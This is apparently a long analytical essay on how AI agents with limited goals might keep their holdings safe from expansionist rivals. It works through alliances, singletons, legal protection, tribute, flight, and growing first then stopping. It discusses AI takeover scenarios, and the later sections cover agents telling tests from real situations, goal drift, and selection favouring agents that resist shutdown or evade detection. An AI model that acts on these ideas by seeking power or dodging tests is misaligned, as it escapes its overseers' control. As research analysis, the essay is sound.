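A satiable agent that has met its goal may have little to spend resources on except more safety. Olson and Zeckhauser make an exception for what they call a *superior good*, which absorbs all of any increase in income. Free protection is like extra income to an ally, so an ally that would spend all its extra income on defense doesn't cut its own contribution when others contribute more. They think this may happen in all-out war, and give the example of Britain, which kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength on its side grew.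 The satiable agent might behave this way even in peacetime.

An agent that accepts a certain level of risk has no reason to contribute anything once its allies' defenses make its holding safe enough, even if it has thousands of units to spare. An agent that prefers to use few resources would shirk for the same reason. Both traits make a satiable agent less likely to expand, but they also make it a worse ally.

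Satiable agents with different goals also have a disadvantage against a rival made of copies. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers software that imitates particular human brains closely enough to do their work. Copies of one such emulation could share the same motives, accept deletion for the good of the group, and restart from a saved state before their values drifted apart. Shulman argues that they could cooperate without legal enforcement. A coalition of independent agents might then have to negotiate how much each member contributes to protection, which a rival made of copies would not need to do. Satiable agents would have the same advantage if they were copies with a common goal.

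### Balancing, buck-passing and bandwagoning

Scholars of international relations distinguish three responses to a powerful neighbor. A state *balances* if it arms or joins an alliance against the neighbor. It *passes the buck* if it leaves others to resist the neighbor. It *bandwagons* if it joins the stronger side.

Waltz expected states to prefer the weaker side because the stronger side threatens them. A state also has more influence over allies that need its help than over a protector that doesn't. Stephen Walt added that states respond to a neighbor's distance, offensive forces and apparent intentions as well as its overall strength. By these tests, satiable agents should join forces against a large expansionist neighbor if they can find allies and are strong enough together to stop it.

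Buck-passing is more attractive when another agent stands between an agent and the rival, or when a single neighbor is strong enough to stop the rival alone. It is safer when defenders have the advantage, because the neighbor will probably hold out, and if it doesn't, the agent will have time to prepare. Waiting is much riskier where the square law holds, because the rival could defeat the agents one at a time with almost no losses and gain resources from each victory.

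Very weak agents may have no choice but to bandwagon with an expansionist rival, especially if it is close to them and no potential allies are. A satiable agent has one advantage here, because it asks for little. An expansionist with 1,000,000 units would lose almost nothing by letting it keep 100. But the expansionist would still gain from taking those 100 units later, and by then the satiable agent might have helped remove everyone who could stop it.

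The timing of a coalition therefore matters a great deal. Balance-of-power theory deals mainly with rising powers, and predicts much less about what states will do once one is already dominant. In the invented example, 100 agents that can each spare 500 units could together deter a rival with 100,000, but not one with 200,000. If each agent waited until the danger was obvious, the coalition might form too late to deter the rival.

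### Permanent alliances and the singleton

Human allies can change sides, so an alliance protects its members only while their partners stay loyal. Bostrom suggests that more advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they had done so. If a general war for resources broke out among such minds, the emerging coalitions would bargain for the support of anyone who hadn't yet joined. Each coalition might contain both his "eudaemonic" agents and their more competitive rivals, so the war would probably not be fought between those two groups. Some eudaemonic agents would make favorable deals with the coalition that eventually won, and they might then be safe forever because no member could later defect.

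A satiable agent could hope for the same deal, but its help would matter most if the coalitions were evenly matched. Under the square law, two forces of 50,000 units would destroy each other. If an agent with 436 units joined one of them, that side would win with about 6,600 units left. If the forces were instead 100,000 and 50,000, the stronger side would end with only about 500 more units if the agent joined it. So if a small agent waits to see which side is winning, that side may no longer need its help.

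The argument does not cover agents that pick the losing side. It also depends on the commitment binding strong agents as firmly as weak ones. If an expansionist could promise to respect its allies' holdings and then break that promise after winning, a satiable ally would be no better off than one that had bandwagoned.

Bostrom points out that a permanent, victorious alliance able to enforce basic laws on its members would amount to a singleton, the single highest-level power he recommends. He would rather create one directly than reach it through a war. A singleton could leave its inhabitants largely alone and still guarantee their property. A smaller coalition that diverts resources from growth to protect modest members will fall behind rivals that don't, but a singleton would avoid this problem because it has no rivals.

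Shulman describes how separate powers might build such an order. Each would contribute copies of its own emulations to joint inspection teams, which would monitor every member for treaty violations. Any inspector could alert the whole world, but the teams' other messages would have to be short and public. The teams would regularly return to saved states, so they couldn't carry home secrets that might help in an attack. The arrangement would work only if the members could verify that the inspectors were what they appeared to be. If more powers joined, it could eventually become a singleton.

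### The danger from the protector

A protector strong enough to guarantee every agent's holdings is usually strong enough to take them. If the 100 agents in the example handed all 43,589 units of defense to one commander, the commander could seize 10,000 units without resistance.

Leaving each member in control of its own 436 units reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a large majority could still profit by attacking the rest. Suppose the outside rival has disappeared, the members still have their arms, and some of them turn out to want more than their holdings. Under the square law, a faction of 70 could defeat the other 30 for a loss of about 2,944 units and take holdings worth 3,000. A faction of 69 or fewer would lose more than it gained. Factions larger than 70 would do better, and 99 members could rob the last one while losing only about two units.

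The outside rival had prevented this. If it were still there, the faction of 70 would end up with about 27,600 units to guard 10,000 units of holdings, far fewer than the 43,589 it would need. An expansionist might therefore be a reliable ally until the common enemy was beaten. Garfinkel (2002) models alliances whose members pool their efforts to win a resource, without assuming that they will stay at peace afterward. Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, consider rivalry between members a basic feature of alliances. The Gulf states saw Saddam Hussein as a long-term risk, so they formed an alliance among themselves and moved closer to the United States before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

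A coalition made up entirely of satiable agents would be much safer, provided its members knew each other's aims.

Olson and Zeckhauser observe that allies who distrust each other keep larger forces, which also strengthen the common defense. But a strong protector may prefer weak allies. The overview of alliances and military spending notes that allies who can defend themselves need their partner less, so a partner may tolerate free riding in return for other concessions. A satiable agent that accepted such a bargain would save resources now but have less power to object if the terms changed.

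Agents under a singleton have nobody outside it to appeal to. Bostrom acknowledges that creating one could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. Shulman makes the same point about his loyal copies, which could enforce a liberal constitution or lasting totalitarianism equally well. A satiable agent must choose between many dangers, each of which it might survive, and one that it probably wouldn't. It should want a singleton only if it has good reason to trust the singleton's rules and some way to keep them from changing.

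### Protection by law

Most people don't need a private army to keep their homes, because they pay taxes for police and courts. Human law could protect a satiable AI agent in the same way. The state would then pool the cost of protection, as a coalition would.

Law can deter theft without defending the property. If a thief who takes a holding of 100 units is caught half the time, and then has to return it and pay a fine, theft stops being worthwhile once the fine reaches 100. If only one thief in ten is caught, the fine has to be 900. Neither figure depends on the thief's size, so an agent with bounded goals wouldn't need more protection as its neighbors grew.

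This works only if the law recognizes that the holding is the agent's. An AI system generally can't own property in its own name today, so a person or company would own the holding and could sell it or switch the agent off. A trustee might hold it on the agent's behalf, but the agent would then depend on the trustee. The state would also need to identify who was responsible for a theft. If one AI agent stole from another through flaws that no human investigator understood, the state would probably need AI systems of its own that it could trust to trace the theft.

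The law also has to stay impartial. Bostrom thinks powerful agents could rob others openly or influence governments to pass laws that unfairly favor them. A satiable agent with little wealth would struggle to compete for that influence. It might do better under rules that also protected many other owners, because a law that let someone seize its holding would then alarm people with more power to resist.

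The hardest requirement is that the enforcer remain stronger than anyone it might have to punish. Taxing agents in proportion to their wealth would help. Suppose 100 satiable agents own 100 units each, an expansionist owns 100,000, and everyone pays 10%. The satiable agents together pay 1,000 units, and the expansionist pays 10,000. If the expansionist's wealth doubles, its tax doubles, and the satiable agents pay no more.

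An expansionist might accept this while it wanted protection from other expansionists. If it grew larger than the state and everyone willing to support the state, it could stop paying. Legal protection is therefore more secure with several large expansionists than with one, as long as they don't agree to rewrite the law.

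## Trade, tribute and being not worth attacking

A satiable agent with no allies or legal protection might still be safe if a rival gained more by leaving it alone than by attacking it. The agent could make peace more valuable to the rival by offering trade or tribute, or it could make sure there was little for an attacker to take.

### Trading with a much stronger party

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models humans dealing with a superintelligence that gives their welfare no weight. It wants zinc, which the humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. In the base case, stealing is better for the superintelligence unless the humans can punish it and would lose less by doing so than by putting up with the theft.

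Thompson then supposes that punishment never works and looks for other restraints. In one version, several equally strong superintelligences can each rob only the humans in their own territory. If one takes everything, its humans move part of their zinc production to a neighbor that takes less, so each superintelligence may prefer to take a little and keep its humans. In another version, the humans have nowhere to go, but they have little reason to make more zinc if they lose everything, so the superintelligence may do better by taxing them.

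Both versions come down to the same comparison. Let S be what the superintelligence gets in the first year if it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets every year if it skims or taxes. If it values a unit next year at δ units today, it holds back when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With invented values of 100 for S, 10 for s and 40 for T, it holds back if δ is at least two-thirds.

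In the bleakest version, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. The humans move first, and they know it would steal any surplus, so they make only what they need to subsist. It can then steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay now for zinc that they will make later. Thompson assumes that ignoring them is better than stealing so little, because theft uses energy and computing power that would be more useful elsewhere. Paying in advance is better still if the superintelligence is patient enough. If the trade is worth 50 units to it on delivery and ignoring the humans is worth 30, it pays as long as it values later zinc at 60% or more of zinc today, and otherwise it ignores them.

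Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if the humans can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the superintelligence is impatient. The last version of the game seems too hopeful because it ends when the humans deliver the zinc. A real superintelligence could then take back whatever it had paid, unless the humans had already used it up.

### When the rival can do the work itself

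A satiable agent can easily threaten to produce no surplus, because it doesn't want one. But everything it holds counts as its subsistence, and that may be worth a lot to someone else. Applying Thompson's assumption that subsistence isn't worth stealing to this agent therefore means assuming that it is already safe.

An expansionist is a more dangerous trading partner while it is growing fast, because it can invest what it seizes. If it can double its resources every year, a unit next year is worth only half a unit today, so in the example it takes everything, however long it expects to live. If its growth slows to 10% a year, δ rises to about 0.91 and taxing becomes the better choice. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but its patience also depends on how fast it can grow.

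The biggest problem is that the rival may be able to make the goods itself. Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even a superintelligence better than humans at making zinc might prefer to leave the zinc to them and use its computing power to design nanomachines. This argument works well when the weaker party contributes labor that nobody else can redirect. But an AI agent contributes what it makes with computers and energy, which a rival could take over and use itself. Suppose the agent uses 100 units of resources to make goods that the rival could make with 60. If the rival seizes the 100 units, it can make the same goods and have 40 units left for nanomachines. Trade protects the agent only if the rival would need more than 100 units to make the goods, perhaps because the agent has a skill that the rival can't copy.

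Thompson thinks a self-sufficient superintelligence would have little reason to steal, although it might still do harm as a by-product, and humanity might have to pay it to stop. But a rival that doesn't need an agent's work may still want that agent's energy.

A large rival may also refuse to trade. In a model by Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), the larger of two countries refuses when the gap in their initial resources is big enough, and refusal is more likely when future conflict is more probable. In another model, by Garfinkel and a co-author, greater gains from trade can reduce arming, and even small gains might sustain peace, but only if the two sides start with more unequal resources. Extreme inequality could help or hurt a satiable agent, depending on which model fits its situation.

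### Paying tribute

An agent with nothing to sell could pay to be left alone. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, explain why a single large payment usually fails. Once paid, the aggressor has as much reason to attack as before and is richer. They mention one possible exception, a legend that the citizens of Rome gave Attila the Hun all their gold, which left him less reason to conquer the city.

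Regular payments work better than a single payment because an aggressor that attacks loses all future payments. They keep the peace as long as the future payments are worth more to the aggressor today than a war. The victim pays if the payments are worth less than what it expects to lose in a war and it believes that paying less would start one. Several medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbors with yearly payments.

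Suppose a rival could seize a holding worth 100 units by using up 40, for a gain of 60. If it earns 5% a year on its resources, a permanent tribute of 3 units a year is also worth 60 to it, so slightly more than 3 would make it better off not attacking. If it grew until an attack used up almost nothing, the tribute needed would rise only to 5. The tribute therefore has a ceiling, however large the rival becomes. But the ceiling is higher for a rival that grows faster, and for one that doubled its resources every year it would be 100 units a year.

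The agent also needs resources beyond its holding to earn the tribute, and these add to what the rival could seize. If the rival earns 5% a year on its resources and would lose nothing by attacking, an agent with a holding of 100 and another 100 in extra resources owes 10 units a year, so the extra resources have to earn 10%. If they earned only 5%, no amount would be enough, because each extra unit would add as much to the tribute as it earned. If an attack would destroy half of what the agent owned, the rival would accept 5 units a year, and earning 5% would be enough.

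### Why the demands may rise

The rival may demand much more than the least it would accept. An agent that would lose its entire purpose in a war might give up everything it could spare to avoid one. Schwarz and Sonin find that an aggressor has limited bargaining power if it can only threaten all-out war. It has much more if it can take visible steps that each carry a small risk of war, which they call brinkmanship. It may then be able to take the victim's whole surplus. An AI agent's rival might do something similar by disabling the agent's computers one at a time.

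Each payment also makes the rival stronger. Schwarz and Sonin show that a lasting peace is still possible if both sides value every additional unit equally. It may not be possible if extra units matter less as a party gets richer, because the weaker side then has a lot to lose if it is wiped out, and its concessions may make that more likely. A satiable agent is an extreme case, since it cares enormously about the units it holds and hardly at all about any others. Strengthening the rival matters most when the two sides are of similar strength, since five units a year make little difference to a rival that already has 1,000,000.

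A strong rival may also struggle to convince others that it will stop at the agreed amount. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that coercion requires a credible threat to punish refusal and a credible promise not to punish compliance. They expect greater power to make the threat more credible but the promise less so. They surveyed a national sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, and describing China as more powerful had both effects. A record of restraint made its assurances more credible.

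According to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), strong states get their way only a third of the time, often because their targets expect punishment even if they comply. They may be right to expect it. Muammar al-Gadhafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003 after he sought and received assurances that the United States wouldn't press for his removal, but in 2011 the United States intervened against his regime.

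Weak states may also refuse because giving in once would damage their reputation. *Goliath's Curse* argues that a challenger could make up for this by demanding less or offering something in return, but that military strength makes it harder to know how much is needed.

A satiable agent is probably safer if its rival collects tribute from many others. If 100 agents each pay 5 units a year, the rival could gain 100 units by seizing one agent's holding, but it would lose 495 units a year from the other 99 if they stopped paying in response. The rival would no longer have this reason to hold back if it could seize all the holdings at once.

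### Holding what nobody else can use

If every attack uses at least 10 units of resources for scouting and travel, an attacker can gain by taking 100 units stored in one place, but not by taking 20 separate stores of 5 units each. An agent might also keep its record on a small device in a place with few other resources. These measures fail once attacks use few enough resources, as with cyberattacks on small targets.

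An agent with few resources may be safe only for a while, because an expansionist has reason to take its best opportunities first. If empty space returns 20 units of resources for each unit used, and the agent's holding would return only 2, the expansionist can leave the holding alone until the empty space runs out. The holding may then be the best target left, and having little is weak protection against a rival that can use any matter or energy.

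Destroying assets on capture works better for some holdings than others. Suppose a prize is worth 100 units, with 80 from working machines and data and 20 from raw materials and an energy supply that would survive any damage. If the agent can reliably wreck the machines and data before losing them, the prize falls to 20. With an exchange ratio of 2 and no captured defenses, the agent then needs 10 units of defense instead of 50. But if almost all the value were in the sunlight falling on a piece of land, the agent would have little to destroy.

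An agent's threat to destroy its own holding is believable when it is about to lose all of it anyway. The threat is much less believable if the rival takes a 100-unit holding 5 units at a time, because the agent wouldn't want to destroy the other 95 to protect 5. A mechanism that carries out the threat automatically might solve this, but it could go off by mistake. With a 0.5% chance of an accident each year, the agent would have about a 39% chance of destroying its own holding within a century.

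None of this helps against a rival that wants to remove a possible future threat. Such a rival would be happy to see the agent destroy itself, and might fake an attack to set off the mechanism. Tribute also becomes much more expensive. In the earlier example, a rival with 1,000,000 units valued the agent's removal at 1,000 units on top of the holding. If it earned 5% a year and could attack at no cost, it would want 55 units a year in tribute instead of 5.

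### Moving away

In Thompson's model, fleeing humans still lose what the local superintelligence takes that year. They are safer because the threat of flight makes robbing them less attractive. An agent guarding something irreplaceable would have to leave before any theft. It could move software quickly if it had somewhere else to run it, but it couldn't do the same with a power plant.

An AI agent that flees may be no safer in its refuge than at home, because whoever owns the computers there can pause it, copy it or change its goal. Thompson suggests that a neighbor might take less because it had little use for zinc or was more benevolent. But competition between refuges ends if they collude or one becomes far stronger than the rest.

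An agent that fled into empty space wouldn't need a host. Suppose it leaves at 20% of the speed of light while its rival's territory expands behind it at 10%. If it stops after 100 light-years, it has 500 years of peace before the rival arrives. It could stay ahead by never stopping, provided the rival never sped up and the agent could take its holding with it. The Andaman Islanders' isolation protected them only until ships could reach them, although Assadi notes that some still live much as they did in the Stone Age. A rival that wanted raw matter would be less likely to leave such places alone.

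### Whether prosperity makes rivals peaceful

Assadi quotes an argument from Ben Garfinkel's *Growth and Civil War* (2023) that prosperity makes conflict less appealing. Richer neighbors are more tempting to rob, but people also care less about each additional dollar as they get richer. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly people become satiated, and Garfinkel uses empirical evidence to argue that this happens quickly enough for the second effect to be larger.

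A raid might double the raider's wealth if it succeeds and kill the raider if it fails. Economists often assume that a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, and if death is no worse than living at bare subsistence, a raider with ten times subsistence wealth would accept up to a 23% risk of death, and one with a thousand times subsistence wealth would accept only about 9%. A raider who valued every unit of wealth equally would accept about a 50% risk at either level. A satiable agent that already had all it wanted would accept no risk.

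*War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which players decided whether to challenge a rival or keep things as they were. They fought most when their economic prospects were declining and least when their prospects were improving. This fits the idea that prosperity encourages peace, but the paper's explanation relies on psychological costs and reciprocity, which an AI agent may not share with people.

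Garfinkel's argument doesn't apply to expansionists, because they never become satiated. Prosperity gives them more to take without making them want it any less. Assadi points out that even the rate at which humans become satiated is a contingent fact about modern psychology and could change.

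## Growing first and stopping later

A satiable agent that can't be safe at its present size might compete as hard as any expansionist until nobody can threaten it, then return to its own aims. For this to work, the agent must keep up with rivals that aim only to grow, and it must still want to stop once it is safe.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman argued for a plan of this kind in 2012. He imagined two neighboring civilizations starting to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost as competitive as the Locusts, because they can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then turn to making people happy.

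The Eudaimonians do have to carry instructions for creating happy lives later. Shulman expects colonizers to use self-replicating probes, which land, build more probes and launch them. Each probe already needs an AI system, astronomical data for navigation and a vast library of engineering. The extra instructions might add one part in a billion to this information, and since information is a small part of a probe's mass, they might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a delay of about four days at nearly the speed of light. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would affect the probes' progress far more.

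This tiny penalty never adds up to enough to matter, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable. If the race were endless, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts would have surrounded them and taken almost everything.

The Locusts might still gain an advantage by burning resources that the Eudaimonians want to keep. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to burn resources too at first, if that noticeably speeds up colonization, and to cut back as the number of unclaimed places falls. How much they would lose depends on whether burning more resources wins more territory. Wei Dai, in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, thinks it does, and offers a simple model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second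 by burning what they have. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total burned. If a player burns c and its rival burns r, it ends up with

0.5 − c + c / (c + r).

In equilibrium each player burns 0.25, half of what it started with. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each, when they could have had 1 each by burning almost nothing.

Others in the discussion think a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources could launch an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more would gain little. Extra energy does save less and less time. Raising a probe's speed from 99.9% to 99.99% of the speed of light takes a bit more than three times as much energy, and the probe arrives about 900,000 years sooner on a trip of a billion light-years. Tripling the energy again saves only about 90,000 more years. But Dai replies that a colonizer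 could use the extra resources to send more ships, including warships, instead of faster ones, and nobody settled the question.

A reader of Shulman's original argument objected that the Eudaimonians must also be able to defend what they capture. If defense takes too many resources, they may have to devote everything they have to fighting forever. Shulman answered that interstellar distances are large. He conceded that defense could interfere with very slow plans, such as extracting energy from a star system over trillions of years, but thought colonists could at least use up their resources quickly on computation.

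This answer works for a satiable agent that could finish its task and switch itself off before an attacker arrived. An agent that has to keep something safe for a million years can't finish early, so it still needs a defense that lasts.

### When the agent wants only a little

Shulman's Eudaimonians want vast resources, because more resources mean more happy lives. They would colonize the universe even if the Locusts didn't exist. A satiable agent holding 100 units would have to expand far beyond its needs purely for safety.

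A satiable agent's modest aims help it in the race. Carlsmith worries that locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which no agent that wanted to use the galaxy would do. A satiable agent can burn it as readily as a locust would, because it doesn't need the galaxy as long as its own holding is somewhere else. The defense it needs may also grow more slowly than its rival does, so it wouldn't have to win as much territory.

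Growing first and stopping later can create much of the danger it is meant to protect against, because others can't tell a satiable agent from an expansionist while it is growing. Suppose 100 satiable agents live near one expansionist, and all of them decide to grow first and stop later. Each now has 100 growing neighbors instead of one, and has to worry that any of them might be dangerous. An agent could show that its aims are limited by destroying its means of expansion, but not until it has finished growing.

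Promising to stop on a particular date wouldn't help a satiable agent much, because an expansionist could wait until then and outgrow it. If two agents of equal size double every year and one stops after 20 years, the other will be about 1,000 times larger by year 30. The satiable agent should stop only when further growth by its rivals no longer threatens it. That might happen when unclaimed resources run out or when distance makes a fixed defense sufficient, but if neither ever happens, the agent would have to keep growing indefinitely.

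Stopping also leaves the agent with resources it doesn't want. Suppose it has grown to 100,000 units and faces an equally large rival under the square law. It needs 100 units for its goal and 4,471 for defense, which leaves about 95,000. If it keeps these in a form that others can use, they become part of the prize, and protecting them would take nearly 100,000 units of defense. If it gives them to the rival, the rival grows and the agent needs about 6,200 units for defense instead of 4,471. Destroying the surplus avoids both problems and would also be good evidence that the agent's aims are limited. But the agent would have to be sure it had no other dangerous rivals, since it couldn't get the resources back.

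### The strategy-stealing assumption

Shulman's argument is a special case of what Paul Christiano called the *strategy-stealing assumption* in 2019. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that its owner can decide how to use later. For example, if a rival gets rich by running factories, the group can run factories too and save the money.

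The name "strategy-stealing" comes from mathematics, where the argument is that an equally good strategy exists. An agent might find that strategy by the same kind of planning that its rival used, without having to watch the rival and copy its moves.

In Christiano's example, an AI with bad aims controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could compete as effectively as the AI. By symmetry, each group should expect as much influence as the AI, so the humans together should end up with 99% of the influence.

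The example relies on a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* (2017). Each of n players chooses an action and receives a share of some total. Shares can't be negative and always add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who the player is. Taylor shows that if a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, and knows the strategy of everyone outside it, it can get an expected share of at least

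(k − 1) / k,

whatever the unknown facts about the environment turn out to be.

For the proof, suppose ten of 1,000 players are outside the coalition, so k is 100. The coalition divides its 990 members into 99 groups of ten, and each group independently chooses its actions using the same probabilities as the ten outsiders. The game's rules are the same for all 100 groups, so each group's expected share of the total is 1%, and the coalition's is 99%. Coalition members need to coordinate only within their groups of ten, no more than the outsiders do.

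The theorem guarantees a coalition at most a proportional share. A coalition with slightly under two-thirds of the players is sure of only half the total, and a commenter on Taylor's post reported that in some games it can't get more. The coalition also has to know its rivals' strategy and be able to adapt it to its own circumstances. A strategy of mining the nearest asteroid is useless to an agent with no asteroids nearby. Taylor calls it a "major problem" that the right way to gather resources depends on facts like an agent's location.

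The theorem guarantees nothing for a minority, as an example from Taylor shows. Everyone picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number split the total. A majority can secretly agree on a random number and take at least 99.9% on average, because outsiders have a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it. This matters because satiable agents may control few resources even if they are numerous. In the earlier coalition example, 100 satiable agents owned a total of 10,000 units and their rival had 100,000. If each unit counts as one player, the satiable agents are a minority of about 9%.

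#### Keeping a share and keeping a holding

Expected influence is also a poor measure of what a satiable agent wants. Suppose 99 satiable agents and one expansionist, all equally strong, compete until one of them owns everything. If they all use the same strategy, each has a 1% chance of winning. The strategy-stealing assumption holds perfectly, but each satiable agent has a 99% chance of losing what it has.

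The satiable agents could do much better as a group, because a satiable winner has no use for the others' holdings. If each agent would leave those holdings alone after winning, each has a 99% chance of keeping what it needs. This requires that the holdings survive the fighting and that the winner is still satiable when it wins.

#### Having something to lose

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build smart AI systems without learning to give them the intended aims. For satiable agents, the most relevant failures arise when an agent has something besides influence to look after.

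An agent can't use the same resources for its goal and for competing. In Christiano's example, if the AI puts everything into gaining influence and the humans put in only a tenth of what they have, the AI's share of the future could rise from 1% to around 10%. A satiable agent that owns 150 units and needs 100 for its goal can invest 50, while an expansionist of the same size invests 150. If both double their investments every year, the expansionist's remain three times as large. This one-time disadvantage doesn't keep getting worse, and an agent that can put its goal on hold during the growth phase avoids it.

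Fragility may be a more serious problem. An AI that only wants paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and humans couldn't make the same threat in return because the AI wouldn't get sick. A satiable agent with one irreplaceable record to protect has the same weakness against a rival that has nothing to protect, and copying the rival's factories and weapons wouldn't remove that weakness.

A rival that cares less about a shared disaster can also gain by threatening one. Dai illustrates this with a game in which at most one of two players wins. The cautious player assigns a value of 3 to its own victory, 2 to its rival's, and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. The reckless player assigns 3 to its own victory and 0 to the other two outcomes.

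The cautious player moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing the disaster. If it passes, the reckless player has the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

The reckless player would press the button, because pressing is worth 1.8 to it and passing only 1.5. If the cautious player passes, its rival therefore has a 60% chance of winning, which makes passing worth 1.2 to the cautious player. Pressing the button is worth 1.8 to the cautious player and surrendering is worth 2, so it surrenders, even though the rules of the game give it no disadvantage.

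In this game, a satiable agent acts like the cautious player and gives in if it expects a victorious rival to leave its holding alone. Surrender isn't necessarily a bad outcome for it, since it never wanted to win for its own sake. But if it expects the rival to take everything, it values the rival's victory at 0 and should press the button, which makes it as reckless as its rival.

Copying also fails if the rival's strategy is to destroy everyone else first. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that a small group might hide until it could launch a successful surprise attack. Its victims would learn the strategy too late to copy it.

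Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true, but is a good enough approximation to reason from. He adds that a large majority doesn't need to copy a dangerous minority, because it can stop the minority instead. Some readers thought his own list showed that the assumption was mostly false. Carlsmith also thinks it may fail in important ways, though he concedes that failures are easy to find if one can pick a rival with any possible values. Satiable agents don't need the proportional share of the future that they could keep under the assumption, and that share may not save them if most of the competing agents are destroyed.

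### Whether the agent would still want to stop

Satiability could disappear during the growth phase in several ways. An agent's final goal might change. The goal might stay the same but never affect what the agent does. Or every satiable agent might keep its goal and be ready to act on it, while expansionists multiply faster and become a larger part of the population.

Accidental changes to the goal are the easiest to prevent. Shulman points out that computers can compare several copies of the same data and correct errors, which should make serious mutations far rarer than in living things. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given position, a majority vote gets that position wrong about three times in a trillion.

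However, error correction doesn't protect the goal when the agent is deliberately changed, because it preserves whatever goal the change produces. An agent that competes at full speed will probably have to redesign or retrain itself often, and may not fully understand the result. Suppose each redesign has a 1% chance of changing the goal. After 70 redesigns, the original goal has about a 50% chance of having survived. If the risk is 0.1% each time, that chance is 93%.

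The limit on a satiable agent's goal seems especially easy to lose. While the agent is growing, it acts the same way whether it wants 100 units or as many as possible, so retraining that rewards only success at growing does nothing to preserve the limit. The agent could lose it early without anyone noticing, including the agent itself. Its developers could test for this by regularly putting it in situations where it should stop, but this would work only if it couldn't tell the tests from real situations.

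Carlsmith suggests that selection may favor value drift, because an agent that comes to value power for itself, rather than as a means, may have a competitive advantage. Agents that don't care whether their values drift also don't use resources to prevent it. This argument is about incentives, not measured rates of goal change in real AI agents, and the advantage might be small. Shulman estimated the burden of carrying another aim at one part in a trillion, although he was considering the weight of the instructions rather than the effort of checking that nothing had altered them.

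The more independent branches an agent expands through, the more likely it is that at least one becomes expansionist. Suppose a satiable agent has 1,000 equal branches, and each has a 0.1% chance of becoming expansionist during the growth phase. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. If one branch changes and doubles every year while the others stop growing, it will be as large as all the rest combined after ten years. The others could easily stop it at the beginning, when it has a thousandth of their combined resources, but they would have to notice it and be close enough to act. Branches in different galaxies might find out millions of years too late.

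Shulman mentions that probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders instead of a complete description of the agent's final goal. The agent could then keep its goal in one well-guarded place, but anyone who learned to forge the orders could take over every probe at once.

#### Aims that never get their turn

Even if an agent's goal survives intact, it may never affect what the agent does. Bostrom worried in his 2004 paper about "eudaemonic" agents that could keep up with their rivals only by permanently suppressing the activities that made them worth having. It matters little that such agents would still enjoy art or friendship if they never have time for either.

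Satiable agents are less exposed to this problem than Bostrom's agents, because many limited goals don't conflict with growth. For example, an agent that wants to preserve a record can keep it safely on a disk while the agent grows. But if the goal requires resources that the agent must keep investing to survive, the agent could spend its whole existence preparing to pursue the goal.

The agent might also keep putting off the end of its growth, because it gives up little by growing and one more year may always make its holding safer. One reader of Shulman's argument remarked that competing aggressively first and turning to other aims only later takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. That is true, but the programmer still has to specify when the agent is safe enough to stop.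 An agent that accepted a fixed level of risk would have a clearer stopping point than one that always wanted to be safer.

### Selection by developers

Expansionist agents can come to outnumber satiable ones even if no agent's goals change. Suppose 90% of AI agents are satiable and 10% are expansionist, and that in each generation developers make 10% more copies of each expansionist agent than of each satiable one because the expansionist agents perform better. After 23 generations the two kinds are about equally common, and after 50 about 93% of agents are expansionist.

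Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that something like this is likely. Natural selection can operate without genes, whenever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI agents will meet all three conditions, and that competition between companies and between militaries will favor agents that gain power and resist being switched off. For example, an agent that only avoids being caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to earn more, and others will copy it. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

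In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that the three conditions are only minimum conditions, and a process can meet them without closely resembling evolution in the wild. Wild evolution mostly works through small, undirected changes passed from parents to offspring, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from one another, replace whole designs at once, and can partly predict what a change will do. They think domestication is a better comparison. Animal breeders can select for docility, and AI developers could likewise select for obedience and a lack of aggression. Even ruthless competition between companies needn't produce selfish AI agents if buyers don't want them.

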